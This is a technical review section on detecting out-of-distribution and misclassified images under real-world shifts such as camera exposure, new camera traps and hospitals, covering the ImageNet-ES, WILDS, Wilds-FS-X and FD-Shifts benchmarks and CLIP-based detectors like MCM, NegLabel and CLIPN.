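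| ISO, shutter speed, aperture | Exposure (darkest = 1) | EfficientNet-B0 | OpenCLIP-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000, 1/4 s, f/5 | 163,840 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 2,000, 1/4 s, f/5 | 20,480 | 19.7% | 39.1% |
| 250, 1/4 s, f/5 | 2,560 | 67.6% | 86.9% |
| 2,000, 1/60 s, f/16 | 133 | 83.8% | 93.8% |
| 2,000, 1/1000 s, f/16 | 8 | 39.4% | 84.3% |
| 250, 1/1000 s, f/16 | 1 | 0.4% | 43.0% |

Both networks fail on the brightest captures, as expected if the sensor recorded almost everything as white. The darkest captures still contain enough detail for OpenCLIP-H to classify 43% of them correctly, but EfficientNet-B0 gets almost none of them right. Under the model-specific rule, a detector should therefore reject almost all of the darkest captures for EfficientNet-B0 but accept nearly half of them for OpenCLIP-H.

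Automatic exposure may have performed poorly partly because of the studio setup. EfficientNet-B0 scored 51% with automatic exposure but averaged 58% across the manual settings, even though some of those were very poor. The camera measured light across the whole frame, and the picture was probably a bright patch in dark surroundings, so the camera likely overexposed it. Consistent with this, all 11 classifiers did worse under automatic exposure when the lamps were off and the surroundings were darkest. A camera trap that photographs a whole sunlit clearing should make this error less often.

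Baek and colleagues report that OpenCLIP-H correctly classified only 45.5% of the automatic exposures of the printed pictures in ImageNet-ES Diverse. An ordinary CLIP model does worse on both the screen captures and the prints. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a mid-sized CLIP model zero-shot and found 87.6% accuracy on the original pictures, 49.0% on automatic exposures of the screen and 37.7% on automatic exposures of the prints. The prints' small size may explain part of the drop on them.

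Im and colleagues also tried seven methods that adapt a CLIP model to each picture after capture. The best reached 58% on the screen captures and 42% on the prints. Adding artificial brightness and colour changes to these methods gave no useful gain, which is consistent with the principle that editing can't restore what the sensor failed to record.

These are all accuracy figures, and no published study appears to have scored a CLIP-based detector, such as MCM, on ImageNet-ES or ImageNet-ES Diverse. The closest test is by Noda and colleagues, who used digital corruptions, renditions and newly collected photographs instead of camera captures. OpenCLIP-H's 79% accuracy means it misclassifies about one capture in five, but we can't tell from that figure whether those captures get low detection scores. If they do, a detector could withhold most of the wrong answers, and the drop in accuracy would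 do little harm beyond extra reviews. But the detector is useless for this purpose if wrong answers score as high as right ones. And if correctly classified captures also score much lower than ordinary photographs, a threshold set on ordinary photographs will reject many of them.

### Choosing another exposure

Baek and colleagues use a detection score for something other than rejecting pictures. Their method, Lens, photographs a scene s at several camera settings p and keeps the shot x(s, p) on which the classifier has the highest confidence:

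p* = argmaxₚ S_MSP(x(s, p))

The classifier then labels the chosen shot. The method needs no labels or retraining, and it can pick a different setting for each scene and each classifier.

Confidence is useful here only if it goes with correct answers. Baek and colleagues plotted it for right and wrong answers on the ImageNet-ES validation captures, and did the same for ViM, ASH, ReAct and KNN. Confidence was generally higher for right answers, while the other four scores overlapped. They then let each score choose the shot. These are the resulting accuracies on the test captures:

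| How the system chooses the shot | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 | Swin-B | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (Lens) | 73.8% | 77.8% | 89.7% | 85.6% |
| ViM | 53.4% | 60.6% | 81.3% | 74.8% |
| ReAct | 53.2% | 60.1% | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| KNN | 53.2% | 60.6% | 81.5% | 74.8% |
| ASH | 47.2% | 55.9% | 61.2% | 3.2% |
| One fixed setting for every scene | 54.1% | 61.2% | 81.5% | 74.8% |

Confidence gives the highest accuracy by a wide margin. The last row shows the accuracy of always using one setting, which Baek and colleagues picked for its average accuracy over many classifiers and both camera sets. ViM, ReAct and KNN come within about a point of that row in every column, and four of their figures match it exactly. Three such different detectors are unlikely to match it this closely unless they choose that setting for nearly every scene. Their scores may all favor that exposure, or something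 in the procedure may have made them default to it. The table is therefore good evidence that confidence works well here, but weaker evidence about how well the other scores rank pictures.

Lens improved accuracy for all 12 classifiers in the main experiment:

| Classifier | Screen, automatic | Screen, Lens | Prints, automatic | Prints, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.1% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 43.3% |
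| EfficientNet-B0 | 51.8% | 81.2% | 21.8% | 45.9% |
| OpenCLIP-H | 79.0% | 93.0% | 45.5% | 74.4% |
| Average of 12 | 59.8% | 85.6% | 34.2% | 59.8% |

EfficientNet-B0 with Lens did slightly better on the screen captures than OpenCLIP-H with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-H is more than 100 times as large. Lens has an advantage in this comparison because it has 27 photographs of each scene, while automatic exposure has one. Any fault in the studio's automatic exposures also favors Lens.

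Lens also provides the closest thing to detection evidence for CLIP on these captures. Choosing the shot on which OpenCLIP-H was most confident raised its accuracy on the prints from 46% to 74%, where the average manual setting gave only 29%, so its confidence must be related to whether its answers are right. But Lens compares shots of the same scene, while a detector has to use one threshold to compare a dim leopard with a well-lit lion, and both with a cheetah. Confidence could work well for choosing among shots of one scene and poorly for detection.

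Baek and colleagues report that capturing all 27 settings took 2.41 seconds, compared with 0.53 seconds for six random settings and 0.16 seconds for the 18 fastest. With EfficientNet-B0, accuracy on the screen was 79% using the fastest 18 and 78% using all 27. On the prints, using only the fastest 18 lowered accuracy from 40% to 31%, probably because paper gives off no light of its own and needs the longer exposures.

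The reported capture times are optimistic because they match the time the shutter is open and seem to leave out the pauses between settings, which lasted one second each in ES-Studio. Nine settings at each of the three shutter speeds take 9 × (1/4 + 1/60 + 1/1000) = 2.41 seconds of exposure, or 0.16 seconds without the nine slowest.

Lens can also choose a shot that the model classifies confidently but wrongly. Im and colleagues examined the shots Lens chose on the prints and found that many of those leading to wrong answers had features far from those of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their own method, MVP, keeps the five shots whose features are closest to those of ImageNet photographs, measured by the mean and variance in CLIP's first three layers. It then makes 63 cropped or mirrored copies of each shot, retains the most confident 3% of all predictions, and takes a vote.

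MVP reached 87.9% on the screen captures and 67.3% on the prints. Lens reached 84.4% and 64.7% with the same CLIP model and learned prompts. When Im and colleagues measured distance in CLIP's last layer instead of the first three, accuracy on the prints fell to 20%. ViM measures distance differently, but it also defines what is normal using features from the end of the network, which seem to be a poor guide to whether a picture is well exposed. Early layers may be better for detecting covariate shift, though Im and colleagues used their distance only to choose shots and did not test it as a detector.

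Lens and MVP suggest that a system could retake a picture instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Suppose a camera photographs a leopard at dusk and the score falls below the threshold. The system could try other exposures before sending the picture to a ranger, and accept the classifier's answer if one of them scores high enough. If every exposure scores low, the animal is more likely to be one the classifier doesn't know, and the ranger should look.

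A system that retakes pictures also needs a new threshold, because each retake gives an unknown animal another chance to pass. If a threshold lets through 5% of single cheetah pictures and the shots were independent, the chance that at least one shot passes would be 26% with six shots and 75% with 27:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26 and 1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.75

The true figures would be lower because shots of one animal resemble each other. The operator should still set the threshold using the best score from each series of shots rather than the scores of single pictures. Neither Lens nor MVP tested this, since both used only known classes. A researcher could do so with the existing captures by leaving some of the 200 classes off the classifier's list.

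Retaking a photo also requires the subject to stay in place. Im and colleagues recommend their method for static scenes such as industrial inspection, whereas a leopard may leave before the second shot. Changing the exposure settings also can't correct every shift. For example, no combination of ISO, shutter speed and aperture will capture a leopard's colour if the only light is an infrared flash.

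## How is the WILDS suite turned into a test of detectors?

A studio can vary light and exposure, but moving to a new camera trap in the field also changes the vegetation, the camera angle and the animals that appear. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets in which changes of this kind arose naturally. Each example is labeled with its domain, meaning the source it came from, such as one camera, one hospital, or one year and region.

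Each domain d has its own distribution P_d of examples and labels, and the training data are a mixture of them:

P_train = Σ_d q_d P_d

Here q_d is the share of the data that comes from domain d. The test data mix the domains in different proportions from the training data. In some datasets, every test domain has a share of zero in training, so the classifier is tested on images from cameras or hospitals it was not trained on. In others, the same domains appear in both training and testing, and only their shares change.

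Koh and colleagues kept only datasets on which standard models did clearly worse after the shift. They left out others they had looked at, including street scenes filmed from cars in different places, because performance hardly fell. WILDS can therefore be used to measure how much a real shift can reduce performance, but not to estimate how often this happens.

### Cameras, satellites and hospitals

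Two benchmarks for detectors draw on three of the ten datasets.

| | iWildCam | FMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Camera-trap photograph | Satellite photograph | Small patch of lymph-node tissue |
| Classes | 182 | 62 | 2 |
| Domains | 323 cameras | 16 years in 5 regions | 5 hospitals |
| Images | 203,029 | 523,846 | 455,954 |
| Training domains | 243 cameras | Before 2013 | 3 hospitals |
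| New test domains | 48 cameras | 2016 and later | 1 hospital |

The iWildCam cameras are in several countries. Of the 182 classes, 181 are animals and one is "empty", for pictures with no animal. Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to training, tuning and testing at random. The 48 test cameras supply 42,791 images. A second test set has 8,154 images from the training cameras, taken on other days, and comparing the two sets shows roughly how much performance drops on a new camera. All pictures from one burst stay in the same set, because otherwise a near-copy of a training picture could turn up in the test.

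In FMoW, the classifier identifies the type of building or land use in a satellite image, and Koh and colleagues report its accuracy in the region, out of five, where it does worst. In Camelyon17, the classifier predicts whether the middle of a tissue patch contains tumour. The patches come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, which differ mainly in how they stain the tissue. Koh and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by choosing the hospital whose patches looked the most distinctive.

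These were the original results:

| | Measure | Familiar domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 47% | 31% |
| FMoW | Accuracy in the worst region | 49% | 32% |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 93% | 70% |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each species, so a species with ten pictures counts as much as one with ten thousand. Ordinary accuracy on iWildCam fell much less, from 76% to 72%, so new cameras mainly hurt the recognition of rare species.

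A lower score on new domains can also mean the new pictures are harder for any classifier. For FMoW, Koh and colleagues controlled for this by training a second network on a mixture of old and recent years and testing both on recent pictures. The 49% comes from that second network. For Camelyon17, they moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71% to 83%, so unfamiliar staining seems to account for at least half of the drop.

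Those figures come from older networks, ResNets and DenseNets, but newer models still show the gap. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, fine-tuned CLIP models on iWildCam, and their best mid-sized model reached a macro F1 of 52% on familiar cameras and 39% on new ones. They describe a somewhat different split of the images, so only the size of the gap can be compared with the earlier figures. Without fine-tuning, the same CLIP model correctly classified 11% of the pictures from familiar cameras and 15% of those from new ones. It had not learned from any of these cameras, so the distinction between familiar and new did not apply to it.

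### Nothing to detect

Koh and colleagues call the test set from new domains "out-of-distribution", but in this report's terms it is covariate-shifted ID, because its classes are the ones the classifier learned. For iWildCam, Koh and colleagues removed every test image whose class did not occur in training, so the test set contains no unknown species for a detector to find.

WILDS was built to measure accuracy, but the WILDS paper lists one extension that is close to detection, which is to let a classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low. The classifier might then stay accurate on the images nearest to its training data, even if it is not robust to the shift as a whole.

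Researchers can turn such data into a detection test by hiding some classes from the classifier, so that pictures of those classes are unknown to it. They can also keep all the classes and check whether low scores coincide with wrong answers.

### Wilds-FS-X: hiding half the classes

Noda and colleagues hid classes. Their benchmark, Wilds-FS-X, follows the full-spectrum rule, under which a detector should accept every known class whatever the conditions. For iWildCam they drew 91 animals at random as the known classes and made the other 90 animals and "empty" the unknown ones. For FMoW they drew 31 known and 31 unknown classes. A detector that needs training gets only pictures of known classes from the training domains. These are the test images:

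| Test images | Known classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, familiar cameras | 3,801 | 4,353 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 14,526 | 28,265 |
| FMoW, familiar years | 5,109 | 6,218 |
| FMoW, new years | 9,601 | 12,507 |

Unlike in the standard protocol, known and unknown pictures come from the same cameras and years, so recognising where a picture came from barely helps a detector. In iWildCam, new cameras supply 79% of the known pictures and 87% of the unknown ones, so a detector that reacted only to whether the camera was new would have an AUROC of 54%. The corresponding AUROC in FMoW is 51%.

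The balance holds for the collection as a whole, but not for each species. Impala live in Africa and ocellated turkeys in Central America, and both are among the ten most common classes in iWildCam. If the draw makes impala a known class and ocellated turkeys an unknown one, a detector can tell many of their pictures apart by the vegetation. Koh and colleagues note that every camera has its own mix of animals, and they suspect that classifiers learn to associate species with places. A detector could learn the same associations. A stricter test would compare known and unknown animals photographed by the same camera.

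Noda and colleagues also report a single AUROC per dataset, which pools familiar and new domains. A low AUROC could mean that the detector fails to distinguish the species on any camera, or that it distinguishes them on familiar cameras but not on new ones. Separate scores would be possible because the camera is recorded for each image.

### Only two datasets, and one draw of the classes

Wilds-FS-X uses two of the ten WILDS datasets, and few of the others would have worked. Four contain text, computer code or molecules. Of the six image datasets, one involves drawing boxes around heads of wheat and another involves estimating wealth. Camelyon17 has two classes, so hiding one would leave the classifier with only one. The last, RxRx1, has microscope pictures of cells after one of 1,139 genetic treatments. The name of a treatment contains little information about how the cells look, so it would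 be of little use to a CLIP-based detector. Results on Wilds-FS-X therefore cover only camera-trap and satellite pictures, and are weak evidence about real-world shift in general.

The random draw is harder to defend. For their ImageNet benchmark, Noda and colleagues deliberately split close relatives between the known and unknown classes. They grouped classes by their immediate parent in WordNet and divided each group, which made dalmatians known and Great Pyrenees unknown. They did nothing similar for iWildCam, so whether an ocelot has another small spotted cat on the opposite side depends on chance, as does the difficulty of the test. With 181 animals, the effects of chance would partly average out if all were equally common. But the ocellated turkey makes up 8% of the pictures in the full dataset and the great curassow another 6%, so the score can change depending on which side a few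 species are assigned to.

The published counts come from one such draw of classes. Repeating the experiment with ten draws would show how much of the difference between two detectors comes from the choice of classes, and would take very little compute for a zero-shot detector.

### How much of the test is empty forest?

"Empty" is by far the largest class in iWildCam. Koh and colleagues report that it makes up 34 to 35% of all pictures, and Wilds-FS-X counts every picture in this class as unknown.

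Neither team's text gives the number of empty pictures in the test sets, but about half of the unknown pictures seems a fair guess. The two iWildCam test sets together have 50,945 pictures, of which 32,618 are on the unknown side. If 34 to 35% of the total are empty, that is between 17,300 and 17,800 pictures, or about 54% of the unknown ones. The true figure could be well above or below this, because the share of empty pictures varies between groups of cameras. A rough estimate that doesn't rely on the 34% is lower. If the draw had divided the animal pictures evenly, with 18,327 on each side, the remaining 14,291 unknown pictures, or 44%, would be empty.

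This matters because AUROC is an average over pairs of one known and one unknown picture. If a share w of the unknown pictures is empty, then

AUROC = w × AUROC(empty) + (1 − w) × AUROC(unknown animals)

If w = 0.54, a detector that always ranks an empty picture below a known animal but can only guess when an unknown animal appears has an AUROC of 0.54 × 100% + 0.46 × 50% = 77%. The best CLIP-based detector that Noda and colleagues tested on iWildCam scored 79%. It may have been detecting only whether there was an animal in the picture, although the published score doesn't prove this.

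The error can also go the other way. A detector with an AUROC of 80% on unknown animals and 30% on empty pictures would score 53% overall, which looks like guessing. Such a detector is plausible because a camera trap photographs the same clearing thousands of times, and a model trained on its pictures may associate that clearing with the peccaries that usually cross it. An empty picture of the clearing would then look to the model like a picture of a peccary.

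Empty pictures are the most ordinary thing a camera trap produces. A ranger wants to detect them so they can be deleted, but wants to look at pictures of unlisted animals. Sending both to the same review pile would make the new species hard to find among pictures of moving grass. Existing programs can already find animals in camera-trap pictures, and many entrants in the original iWildCam competition ran one of these, MegaDetector, before classifying anything. A system with such a filter would pass few empty pictures to the detector.

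The labels also make known and unknown images harder to separate. Koh and colleagues mention that some ecologists gave one label to a whole burst of photos, so a frame taken after the animal had left is still labelled with that animal. If the animal is a known class and "empty" is an unknown one, the detector has to accept that frame and reject an almost identical one labelled "empty".

Evaluators can fix this problem without new photographs by reporting the AUROC separately for empty pictures and unknown animals, or by leaving out the empty pictures.

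### FD-Shifts: do low scores go with wrong answers?

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that papers on OOD detection usually state the goal of catching a classifier's mistakes but then test whether a score separates one collection of images from another. The paper's benchmark, FD-Shifts, keeps the WILDS classes as they are and applies the model-specific rule, so a detector should accept an image only if the classifier gets it right.

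Jaeger and colleagues also object to measuring this with AUROC alone. Some detectors come with their own way of training the classifier, which changes the mistakes it makes. A method that added easily detected mistakes would raise its own AUROC. They therefore use a measure that penalises both bad ranking and bad classification.

It rests on two quantities. Coverage is the share of images that the detector accepts, and risk is the share of wrong answers among those. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is roughly the average risk over all thresholds, and lower is better. With c_t and r_t for the coverage and risk at step t,

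AURC = Σ_t (c_t − c_{t−1}) × (r_t + r_{t−1}) / 2

Suppose a classifier gets three of five animals right, and two detectors rank the five answers differently. Each column adds the answer with the next-highest score.

| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A, next answer | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Detector A, risk | 0% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 40% |
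| Detector B, next answer | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Detector B, risk | 0% | 0% | 33% | 50% | 40% |

If both curves start at zero risk, the area is 0.257 for A and 0.207 for B. Even a perfect ranking, with both wrong answers last, would give 0.09, because the classifier still makes two mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues multiply AURC by 1,000, so they would report these values as 257, 207 and 90.

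A and B have something else in common. In each, a right answer outranks a wrong one in four of the six possible pairs, so their AUROCs for telling right from wrong are both 67%. A has the higher AURC only because one of its mistakes comes near the top, where it counts in the risk at almost every threshold. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weight excessive. They divide the accepted mistakes by the number of all images instead of the number accepted. The area under the new curve, AUGRC, then depends only on the accuracy a and the AUROC for right against wrong answers:

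AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

This gives 0.333 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.16 for both detectors. Whether A and B deserve the same score depends on how they are used. An operator who accepts only the most confident 40% of answers would much prefer B.

### Results on new cameras and a new hospital

Jaeger and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on iWildCam and another on Camelyon17, and compared MSP with more elaborate scores. The table gives AURC times 1,000.

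| Score | iWildCam, familiar cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | Camelyon17, familiar hospitals | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62 | 70 | 10 | 143 |
| MSP with dropout | 53 | 66 | 7 | 151 |
| Max-Logit | 90 | 88 | 10 | 143 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 144 | 5 | 132 |
| Deep Gamblers | 101 | 89 | 4 | 218 |

"MSP with dropout" runs the network 50 times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs. ConfidNet trains an add-on to estimate how probable the true class is. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain.

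On iWildCam, MSP clearly beats every newer score. With a transformer in place of the ResNet, the Mahalanobis detector had an AURC of 170 on new cameras, compared with 71 for MSP. Results on Camelyon17 are mixed. ConfidNet beats plain MSP on both the familiar hospitals and the new one, while Deep Gamblers is the best of the five on the familiar hospitals and the worst on the new one. Small differences on the new hospital probably mean little, because when Koh and colleagues trained the same network ten times with different random starts, its accuracy there varied with a standard deviation of six points.

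Much of the rise in AURC from 10 to 143 must come from the classifier rather than the detector. If the ResNet was about 70% accurate at the new hospital, as Koh and colleagues' network was, scores in random order would give an AURC of about 300 and scores in perfect order about 50. At 143, MSP still separates right answers from wrong ones much better than chance.

The small rise on iWildCam is misleading for a different reason. AURC counts every picture equally, and most pictures show common classes. A detector could miss most mistakes about rare species and score only a few points worse, even though new cameras cause those mistakes and conservationists care about them most. Nobody appears to have published a risk-coverage curve for iWildCam that weights species equally.

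Jaeger and colleagues also tested detectors on unknown species by hiding a random 40% of the iWildCam classes, drawn again for each run. They dropped misclassified pictures of known species from the evaluation so that the result would reflect the hidden classes, and they counted every accepted picture of a hidden class as a mistake. Even on this task, which OOD detectors are designed for, MSP did better than Max-Logit (217 against 240, where lower is better), and MSP with dropout did better still (180). With the transformer, MSP scored 267 and Mahalanobis 360. If the "empty" class was included in the draw, it was known in some runs and unknown in others, which would make the averages hard to interpret.

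Jaeger and colleagues found that, across all their datasets, no published method beat the softmax baselines over a realistic range of shifts. Scores designed for OOD detection beat them mainly when the unknown images were of an entirely different kind, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

They also found a rounding problem that isn't specific to wildlife images. When a network is very confident, the computer may round its top probability to exactly 1, which gives all such pictures the same score. Storing the iWildCam logits with 16 bits instead of 64 raised MSP's AURC from 69 to 82, a larger increase than the move to new cameras caused. Rounding may partly explain some reported improvements over MSP.

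*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) later applied the same protocol to many newer detectors. It ranked them by both AURC and AUGRC and used statistical tests to find groups that were effectively tied for the lead. Scores based on the classifier's probabilities, including MSP, again led at catching mistakes on ordinary test images. When the unknown images were far from the training data, scores based on distances and directions in feature space did better on a convolutional network. On a transformer, GradNorm and a score based on how well compressed features reproduce the originals were the most consistent.

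This agrees with the FD-Shifts pattern but doesn't test it again under real-world conditions. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier trained on Tiny-ImageNet and on CIFAR, another collection of very small web pictures, and took their shifted images from collections with different classes. They used no WILDS data and no known classes under changed conditions. The 2022 results are still the main evidence on whether a score can flag a classifier's mistakes at a new camera or a new hospital, and they predate most of the detectors now in use.

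## How do CLIP-based detectors fare as the shift becomes more realistic?

Noda and colleagues tested nine CLIP-based detectors on Wilds-FS-X and on two simpler benchmarks that lead up to it, ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X. The simplest detector, MCM, scores an image by its highest softmax probability over the class names, and the other eight add to this method.

### Scoring parts of the picture

MCM compares the class names with a single vector for the whole picture. If a leopard fills only one corner of a camera-trap frame, that vector mostly describes grass and trees, and its match with "leopard" may be weak. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, therefore also use the features that CLIP computes just before it pools them into one vector. The CLIP model in these tests has one such feature for each square of a 14 × 14 grid. Let sᵢᵣ be the similarity between class i and square r. The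 local score is the highest probability that any class reaches in any square, and GL-MCM adds it to the MCM score with a weight λ:

S_local(x) = maxᵢ,ᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵣ/τ)

S_GL-MCM(x) = S_MCM(x) + λ × S_local(x)

A larger λ suits images that contain other things besides a known object. With λ = 0.5 and ImageNet as the known classes, GL-MCM lowered the average FPR95 on plants, scenes and textures from 43% to 35%. The local score alone had an FPR95 of 74%, probably because one patch rarely shows enough of a large object to identify it.

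### Texts that a known image should not match

MCM lets CLIP choose only among the known class names, so even a photo of an empty clearing has a best match among "leopard", "lion" and "buffalo". *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces NegLabel, a detector that adds 10,000 "negative" labels. NegLabel draws them from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, keeping the words least similar to the known class names. It ranks each word by the fifth percentile of its distances to the class names, so that a single odd class name can't rule the word out.

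With sᵢ for an image's similarity to known class i and nⱼ for its similarity to negative label j, the score is

S_NegLabel(x) = Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / (Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) + Σⱼ exp(nⱼ/τ))

where τ is 0.01. Jiang and colleagues divide the negative labels into 100 groups, compute the score with each group, and average the results. A chance match with one word then affects only one group.

NegLabel's numerator sums the terms for all known classes, whereas MCM's includes only the term for the best-matching class. The example below shows the effect with three known classes and three negative labels, using invented similarities and τ = 1 for MCM.

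| Image | leopard | lion | buffalo | thicket | brickwork | invoice | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared leopard | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.336 | 0.999 |
| Empty clearing | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.339 | 0.056 |
| Cheetah by day | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.342 | 1.000 |

MCM scores the infrared leopard lowest of the three images because "lion" matches it as well as "leopard" does. This confusion barely affects NegLabel's score, and NegLabel rejects the clearing by a wide margin. But it scores the cheetah highest, because a cheetah looks far more like a leopard than like negative labels such as "thicket" or "invoice".

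Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of extra labels with a simple model. Suppose an image matches each negative label with probability p₁ if its class is known and p₂ if its class is unknown. With M labels, the average number of matches differs between the two groups by M(p₂ − p₁), while the random spread grows only with √M. More labels therefore separate the groups better if p₂ is larger than p₁, but don't help if the two are equal. It is plausible that p₂ is larger when the unknown images show orchids or kitchens. It is less plausible when they show cheetahs and the known classes include "leopard" and "lion", because the words NegLabel chose for being unlike those classes will usually be unlike "cheetah" too.

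The experiments fit this account. The AUROC was 53% with only the 100 words furthest from ImageNet's class names, apparently because those words are far from nearly every image, known or unknown. It rose to 94% with 10,000 words and fell to 93% with 50,000.

Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask a language model to name classes that might turn up. Their detector, EOE, computes the softmax over known and generated labels together and subtracts a penalty:

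S_EOE(x) = (highest probability of a known class) − 0.25 × (highest probability of a generated label)

A generated label can help reject an unknown class without naming it exactly. In one test, CLIP matched pictures of steam locomotives to the generated label "submarine", which was enough to reject them. The prompt given to the language model matters more than an exact match. One version asks for other species of the same type, which could produce "cheetah". Another asks for lookalikes from outside the class's own group, which should exclude "cheetah". Noda and colleagues used the second version on all three of their benchmarks.

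CLIPN addresses a weakness in CLIP's handling of negation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, found that CLIP fails to match pictures of dogs and cats correctly with phrases such as "a photo without the dog". They copy CLIP's text encoder and train the copy on captions turned into negatives. If f is the image vector, g the ordinary text vector and g′ the vector from the new "no" encoder, the probability that the negative text fits is

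p_no = exp(f · g′/τ) / (exp(f · g/τ) + exp(f · g′/τ))

Training pushes p_no towards 0 for the image's own caption and towards 1 for the captions of other images. A second loss term pushes the ordinary and negative versions of each caption apart. In the variant that Noda and colleagues tested, the "no" texts reduce the probabilities of the known classes and give a probability for an extra "unknown" class. CLIPN needs a large set of captioned images to train on, but no pictures of the known classes.

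### Prompts learned from pictures

Noda and colleagues trained the last four detectors, which are few-shot methods. CoOp replaces the words around the class name, such as "a photo of a", with vectors that it learns from 16 labelled pictures per class. LoCoOp does the same but also uses parts of those pictures, such as the background, as examples of what is unknown.

NegPrompt first learns ordinary prompts from 16 images per class, then freezes them and learns negative prompts. IDPrompt takes more resources to train, so it was trained on only one image per class. It takes 256 random crops of each image, trains on 32 of them, and uses crops that match the class poorly as substitutes for unknown images.

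Noda and colleagues scored CoOp with MCM and LoCoOp with GL-MCM, so comparing each method with its scoring function alone isolates the effect of the learned prompts.

### From web photographs to field data

These are the AUROCs, in per cent. "Common" pools iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and "hard" pools SSB-hard and NINCO.

| Detector | Common | Hard | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | iWildCam | FMoW |
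|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5 | 63.7 | 74.3 | 68.8 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
| GL-MCM | 92.1 | 67.4 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 52.9 |
| NegLabel | 94.8 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| EOE | 93.1 | 67.9 | 77.1 | 71.8 | 62.7 | 55.5 |
| CLIPN | 93.8 | 82.5 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 61.6 | 55.9 |
| CoOp | 92.4 | 67.5 | 76.6 | 69.4 | 71.4 | 56.4 |
| LoCoOp | 93.5 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 68.4 | 65.5 | 56.0 |
| NegPrompt | 92.7 | 76.9 | 81.0 | 75.1 | 57.6 | 56.3 |
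| IDPrompt | 90.4 | 60.4 | 67.4 | 62.3 | 60.2 | 51.4 |

No detector ranks first on every dataset. NegLabel is first on the common datasets, eighth on ImageNet-X and first again on iWildCam. NegPrompt is first on ImageNet-X but last on iWildCam. On FMoW, all nine detectors score between 51% and 57%, so none does much better than guessing.

### Sibling classes

ImageNet-X has 500 known and 500 unknown classes, with 25,000 pictures in each group. The dalmatian and the Great Pyrenees, both dog breeds, are in different groups. All the pictures come from ImageNet, so a detector can't use differences in photographic style between collections to tell the groups apart.

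Every detector loses between 12 and 23 points compared with the common sets, even though the list of known classes is only half as long. The benchmark could still be stricter. The 1,000 classes have 558 parents in WordNet, so at least 116 classes have no sibling to place on the other side of the split between known and unknown. Many ImageNet pictures also show several objects, as Miyai and colleagues point out, so some "unknown" pictures probably contain a known class.

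NegLabel's 23-point drop is expected from how it works, since its negative labels are equally far from "dalmatian" and "Great Pyrenees". NegPrompt drops the least, perhaps because it learns its negatives from pictures of the known classes and can place them closer to the boundary.

CLIPN's lead on the hard sets doesn't carry over to ImageNet-X, and some of that lead may come from something other than recognising classes. About nine in ten of the hard images come from SSB-hard, where Bitterwolf and colleagues found images containing known classes. Because of these images, even a perfect detector would score only about 81% on the pooled hard sets, yet CLIPN scored 82.5%. The 81% limit is a rough estimate based on a small sample.

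### Shifted pictures on both sides

ImageNet-FS-X keeps the ImageNet-X images and class split, and adds about 25,000 shifted images from ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C to each of the two sides, the known and unknown classes. In the OpenOOD version of this test, only the known side has shifted images, so a detector scores lower if it reacts to style. In ImageNet-FS-X, style is nearly the same on both sides, so it barely helps a detector tell known classes from unknown ones.

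All nine detectors lose points again, from 3.7 for NegLabel to 7.3 for CLIPN. Noda and colleagues also report AUROC for each source. All the detectors do best on ordinary ImageNet pictures, then on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, and worst on the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C. AUROC on ImageNet-C is more than 20% lower than on ordinary pictures, and MCM's falls below 60%.

Adding covariate shift hardly changes the ranking of the detectors. Noda and colleagues report a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.90 between the rankings with and without it, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones. They conclude that the added shift doesn't substantially alter which method is best. But some of this agreement is built into the comparison, because both tests use the same classes and share images. Half the in-distribution images and half the out-of-distribution images in the shifted test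 come from ImageNet-X, so a quarter of the image pairs used to compute each AUROC are the same as in the ImageNet-X test.

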